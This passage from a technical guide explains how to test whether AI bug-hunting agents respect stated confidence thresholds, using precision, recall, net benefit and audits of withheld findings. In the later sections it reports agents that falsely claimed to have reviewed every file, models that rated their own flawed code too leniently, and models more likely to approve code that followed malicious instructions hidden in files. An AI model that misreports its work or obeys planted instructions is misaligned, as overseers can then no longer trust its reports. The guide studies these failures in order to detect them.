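The developer then runs the agent on the same cases at thresholds of, say, 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 90%, starting a new session each time. Testing two or three settings isn't enough. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, trained a small model to answer or abstain at stated thresholds of 50% and 90%. Its results at those two thresholds look sensible, with 31% of questions answered at 50% and almost none at 90%, but at 30% it answered only 17%, when it should have answered more than at 50%.

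Each setting needs several runs because identical instructions can produce very different results. In three searches without special guidance, DeepSeek found 18, 0 and 14 bugs that weren't already public.

The developer should also test prompts that describe the same tolerance in different ways. For a threshold of 40%, one prompt could give the percentage, and another could say that the recipient would check five borderline reports to find two real bugs. Two more could state the 40% threshold, with one describing a tired volunteer and the other a bank. In Moon's tests of 12 versions of small open models, three wordings of the same 75% rule produced average abstention rates of 10%, 24% and 35%. Unrelated instructions can have an even larger effect. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" made the specially trained model answer more than 90% of questions at a threshold of 75%, up from 1%.

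A prompt's tone may also affect the search. In *Trust Over Fear* (2026), an agent whose prompt expressed trust in it found fewer problems overall than one with an ordinary prompt, but more hidden ones.

A graph of the results should show the stated threshold along the bottom and separate curves for precision, recall and the number of reports. A second graph of precision against recall helps when comparing agents. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) plots 12 combinations of tool and model on such a graph. Its own tool had a precision of 25% to 38% and a recall of 12% to 20%, depending on the model. Claude Code, with two of the models, had a higher recall of 23% to 29% but a precision of only 7% or 8%. Each combination appears as a single point, whereas an agent that follows a stated threshold should produce a curve, with one point for each threshold tested.

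### What a pass looks like

An agent that follows its threshold should meet four conditions:

- At every setting, precision is at least as high as the stated threshold.
- The number of reports grows as the threshold falls.
- Findings reported at a strict setting also appear at more lenient ones.
- Rewording the same tolerance changes little.

Checking the condition about strict and lenient settings can reveal that an agent is inconsistent even when its totals look reasonable. If it reports 50 findings at 60% and a different set of 70 at 40%, the number of reports has grown as it should, but the agent isn't applying a consistent cut-off. Moon checked this for individual questions and found that one model made inconsistent decisions on 40% of them.

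Some inconsistency comes from chance, because an agent may look in different places on each run. The developer can measure this by comparing two runs at the same setting. The developer can also test the decision separately from the search by giving the agent a fixed list of suspected bugs and asking which ones it would report at each threshold. If a separate filter applies the threshold, findings reported at a strict setting automatically appear at lenient ones too, but the agent can still search badly or have poor precision.

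An agent can meet the precision target even if it applies a much lower threshold than the volunteer asked for. Suppose she asks for 40% and the agent applies 10%. It reports 74 real bugs and 111 false ones, a precision of exactly 40%, so it passes. But according to the earlier figures, she gains nothing from an agent with that setting.

Wu and colleagues add that the share of the model's withheld findings that are correct should be below the threshold. This condition catches an agent that is far too cautious, but it is easy to meet when real problems are rare.

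A better check is to compare two nearby thresholds and measure how many of the findings reported only at the lower one are real. When the security team compared thresholds of 40% and 30%, about 35% of these added findings were real, as expected from an agent that applies both thresholds correctly. If only 10% had been real, the agent would have been reporting findings well below the stated threshold.

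### Average shortfall and net benefit

*Average shortfall* measures how far precision falls below the stated threshold. He and colleagues, who call it average overconfidence, define it for $K$ thresholds $t_1, \dots, t_K$ as

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\bigl(0,\;t_k-\text{precision at }t_k\bigr)$$

If precision is 30%, 50% and 70% at thresholds of 20%, 60% and 90%, the shortfalls are 0, 10 and 20 percentage points, and the average is 10. Extra precision at one setting doesn't make up for a shortfall at another. But an agent that reported a single certain bug at every setting would have a perfect score, so this measure needs to be used with another one.

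*Net benefit*, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006 for medical tests, also counts what the agent finds. For $N$ items and a threshold $t$, it is

$$\text{net benefit}=\frac{\text{hits}}{N}-\frac{\text{false positives}}{N}\times\frac{t}{1-t}$$

Vickers and colleagues compare net benefit to the profit of a wine importer who buys in euros and sells in dollars. Correct reports are the income, false reports are the spending, and $t/(1-t)$ is the exchange rate between them, where $t$ is the threshold. At a threshold of 40%, each false report cancels two-thirds of a correct one. A net benefit of 0.003 is equivalent to reporting 30 real bugs and no false ones in 10,000 items.

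The score that He and colleagues use for confidence targets is closely related. A right answer earns $1-t$, a wrong one loses $t$, and an abstention earns nothing. With findings in place of answers, the average score is

$$\frac{\text{hits}\times(1-t)-\text{false positives}\times t}{N}=(1-t)\times\text{net benefit}$$

The two measures rank agents the same way at any one threshold. Their averages over several thresholds can rank agents differently, because multiplying by $1-t$ gives strict thresholds less weight. In one of Moon's comparisons at a 90% threshold, two methods differed by 0.063 before this multiplication and 0.006 after it.

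The next table compares the net benefit of two agents on 10,000 items with 100 real bugs. The first is the agent from earlier examples, which adjusts what it reports to the threshold. The second is about as good at telling bugs from harmless code but reports the same findings at every threshold.

| Stated threshold | Adjusting agent: real / false | Precision | Net benefit | Fixed agent: real / false | Precision | Net benefit |
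|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 74 / 111 | 40% | 61.7 | 30 / 3 | 91% | 29.7 |
| 40% | 51 / 19 | 73% | 38.3 | 30 / 3 | 91% | 28.0 |
| 80% | 28 / 2 | 93% | 20.0 | 30 / 3 | 91% | 18.0 |

Neither agent has any shortfall, but the adjusting agent has a higher net benefit at every setting, and at 10% its net benefit is more than twice the fixed agent's. A developer who looked only at precision would probably choose the fixed agent, because its precision is much higher at the two lower thresholds. Multiplying net benefit by $S-V$, which is three hours for the volunteer, gives the time an agent saves her. At 40%, the adjusting agent saves her 115 hours a week and the fixed agent saves her 84.

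Vickers and colleagues also recommend comparing a test with treating everyone and treating no one. Here, reporting nothing has a net benefit of zero, so an agent that scores below zero is worse than no agent. At a threshold of 10%, reporting all 10,000 items scores −1,000.

The AUROC can't replace net benefit, because it doesn't measure whether the probabilities are right. If a model divided every patient's risk by ten, its AUROC wouldn't change, but a man with a 40% risk of serious cancer would hear that it was 4% and might refuse a biopsy. *Decision curve analysis* describes a real comparison of two prostate cancer models in which the one with the higher AUROC, 0.67 against 0.61, was somewhat miscalibrated.

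### How agents fail and how to spot it

An agent that reports very little can have high precision but low recall and a net benefit near zero. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial code reviewer, came close to this pattern in the test by Pereira and colleagues. About 78% of its comments were useful, but it found only 8.1% of the known defects, while the best agents found about a third. "Useful" included suggestions unrelated to the known defect, so 78% isn't its precision for bugs.

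Other agents behave the same way at every threshold, which shows up as flat lines on the graph. Moon found that telling models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate at a 75% threshold from 20% to 91%. But with the same instruction, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point. Someone who tested only the 75% threshold might have wrongly concluded that the models had become properly cautious.

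To find the cause of a flat line, the developer can give the agent the probability and ask only whether to report. If the agent gets this wrong, it isn't applying the threshold. If it gets this right but still ignores the threshold in its own searches, it may not have a usable estimate of its confidence. Two of the larger models Moon tested, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, responded fairly well to probabilities in the prompt but barely changed how often they answered when they weren't given one.

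A strict instruction might also make an agent search less. The signs are fewer files opened, less money spent and fewer weak findings in the log. Momeu and Sen gave DeepSeek rules that demanded strong evidence for each finding, with no other guidance. In three searches, it filed 65 findings instead of 87 and spent an average of \$0.52 instead of \$0.93. The difference could partly be chance, since there were only three searches of each kind.

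The rules may also have made Claude hold back more real bugs. With the full guidance, 28 of the 91 suspicions it set aside were real, compared with 13 of 124 without guidance. Momeu and Sen changed the rules about evidence, not a stated probability, so a strict percentage might not have the same effect.

The developer shouldn't rely on the agent's own account of its search. In the tests by Smyth and colleagues, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs, they either claimed to have reviewed everything or didn't mention the gap. If a strict threshold shortens the search, one remedy is to filter findings in a separate step, as *PROBE* (2026) does. It instructs the agent to report every plausible bug it can give a concrete reason for.

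An agent may also confuse severity with confidence. It might report a catastrophic bug that is 10% likely to be real to someone who set a 40% threshold, or withhold a trivial bug it is sure of. To test this, the developer can plant severe and minor bugs, some of each with strong evidence and some with weak. If the agent applies the threshold only to confidence, it should report severe and minor bugs about equally often when the evidence is equally strong.

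Language models are poor at recognising minor problems. *Narratives Mislead* (2026) had eight models rate the severity of bug reports, and none recognised more than one of the 25 low-severity reports. The paper suggests that one plausible attack is enough to justify a high rating, while a low rating requires ruling out anything worse. It didn't measure whether the models were also too confident that severe bugs were real, so a developer would have to test that directly.

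An agent may be too lenient when it reports on its own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write code and then rate whether it was correct. When a model rated its code in a new conversation, the ratings separated good code from bad almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. When it wrote and rated the code in the same response, the AUROC fell to 0.89, mostly because it rated bad code too highly. In another test, models were five times as likely to approve code that followed malicious instructions hidden in the files.

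The bias was much weaker, or absent, when someone else had written the code, so a test that used only bugs planted by other people could miss it. The developer should have the agent do some work, ask it to report problems in the same conversation, and compare its confidence with that of a fresh copy reviewing the same work. If the gap is large, an overseer should have the fresh copy or a different model write the reports.

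A threshold that works on familiar material may fail elsewhere. Moon calibrated a separate filter on questions from one collection, TriviaQA, and applied it to another, PopQA. At a threshold of 75%, the filter let through 29% of the answers and scored worse than it would have by answering nothing. When calibrated on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, it was too cautious. Rodriguez and Rohrbach's maths-trained model, limited to at most 5% errors, could answer 42.4% of maths questions but only 15.9% of questions on other subjects. Testers of a bug-hunting agent should include projects, programming languages and types of bug that played no part in training or calibration, and report the results for these separately.

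### How many cases are enough

Suppose the agent makes 100 reports at one setting and 85 are real. Its true precision could plausibly be anywhere from 77% to 91%. This range comes from the Wilson formula, where $\hat p$ is the observed share, $n$ is the number of reports and $z=1.96$ for 95% confidence:

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\;z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

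| Reports checked | Real | Plausible range for true precision |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17 | 64% to 95% |
| 100 | 85 | 77% to 91% |
| 400 | 340 | 81% to 88% |
| 1,000 | 850 | 83% to 87% |

The developer can't tell from 100 reports whether the agent meets a target of 80%, or even 90%, but can conclude from 400 that it very probably meets 80% and misses 90%. Halving the range of uncertainty takes about four times as many reports. Collecting enough is hardest at strict settings, where the agent makes few reports.

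For recall, $n$ is the number of planted bugs, so adding harmless files doesn't make the estimate more precise. Running the agent ten times on the same 20 bugs shows how much its results vary, but it doesn't provide 200 independent tests, because those 20 bugs may be unusually easy or hard. Pereira and colleagues allow for a similar problem by keeping all the comments on one code change together when they calculate uncertainty.

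### Checking what the agent withholds in live use

Once the agent is in use, recipients check the findings it reports and soon learn what share are correct, but someone has to arrange a separate audit of the findings it withholds.

Suppose the volunteer's agent logs every finding it is more than 4% confident in and reports those above 40%. Each week, it withholds 273 findings, of which 33 are real. If someone else checks a random 30 of the withheld findings each week, after four weeks they will have checked 120 and found about 15 real bugs. Based on that sample, probably between 8% and 20% of all withheld findings are real, or about 21 to 54 bugs a week.

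Any threshold will hide some real bugs, so the auditors should check more of the findings just below it, along with a smaller random sample of the rest. If 60% of the findings to which the agent gave a 30% to 40% chance of being real prove correct, the agent is underconfident and needs recalibrating.

An audit of the log can't find bugs the agent never noticed. Li and colleagues estimated such misses in their study of add-on packages for AI agents. The first stage of their automated scan, SkillTriage, excluded 15,320 packages that contained code. They checked a random 200 of these and found one that was vulnerable.

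A rate of one in 200 implies about 77 vulnerable packages among all those excluded, but the true share could plausibly be as high as 2.4%, or nearly 370 packages. The researchers had confirmed 315 vulnerable packages among those the scan flagged, so the best estimate of recall from this sample alone is 80%, but recall could be as low as 46%.

The published estimate of 89% came from a more targeted search. Li and colleagues wrote extra rules for dangerous code that the first stage could have overlooked. The rules matched 172 excluded packages, and the researchers reviewed 90 of them. From these results, they estimated that the scan had missed about 39 vulnerable packages, with a range of 24 to 64. That gives a recall of

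$$\frac{315}{315+39}\approx 89\%$$

with a range of 83% to 93%. This is much more precise than the random sample, but it depends on the extra rules covering every important kind of miss. The random sample offers a modest check on that assumption, because the one vulnerable package it contained was also one that the rules had found.

Almost all the misses occurred because the scan ignored JavaScript files with two less common extensions. After the researchers included those files, they confirmed 32 more vulnerable packages and estimated that about five remained. Lowering a reporting threshold would not have recovered any of those 32.

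### When conditions change

The number of weekly reports may suddenly double because bugs have become more common, because harmless code has started to look more suspicious, or because someone has updated the agent's model or prompt. The developer can narrow this down by rerunning the agent on the original test set. Different results mean the agent has changed. If the results are the same, the new code is probably the cause, and the share of recent reports that are real will help the developer tell whether there are more bugs or more false alarms.

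Someone should also ask recipients to reconsider their threshold when their costs or staffing change, or when their behaviour no longer fits what they asked for. A security team that asked for a threshold of 33% but now leaves half its reports unopened may have less time than it expected, or may have lost trust in the agent after a run of false positives. A higher threshold might suit a team that is short of time, but if the agent has become overconfident, the developer should fix that first.

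Software that adjusts the threshold automatically, using only the reports people dismiss, will tend to set it too high, because dismissals reveal false positives but not the real bugs that went unreported. At the bank's threshold of 4%, only about a quarter of the reports are real, so its engineers will dismiss about three out of four even when the threshold is right. If the software raised the threshold until 90% of reports were real, the bank would hear about 33 bugs a week instead of 84, and the agent's value would fall from 3,598 hours to about 1,600.

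The developer should therefore consider dismissals only alongside audits of withheld findings. The developer can also compare the threshold with the share of reports just above it that were real. For the bank, that share should be about 4%, so even a long run of dismissals may be no reason to change anything.

People also dismiss reports for reasons unrelated to confidence. A report may be a duplicate, describe a bug too minor to fix, or arrive on a busy day. The volunteer could record her reason with one click, and the developer should correct the agent's confidence using only the reports she marks as false.
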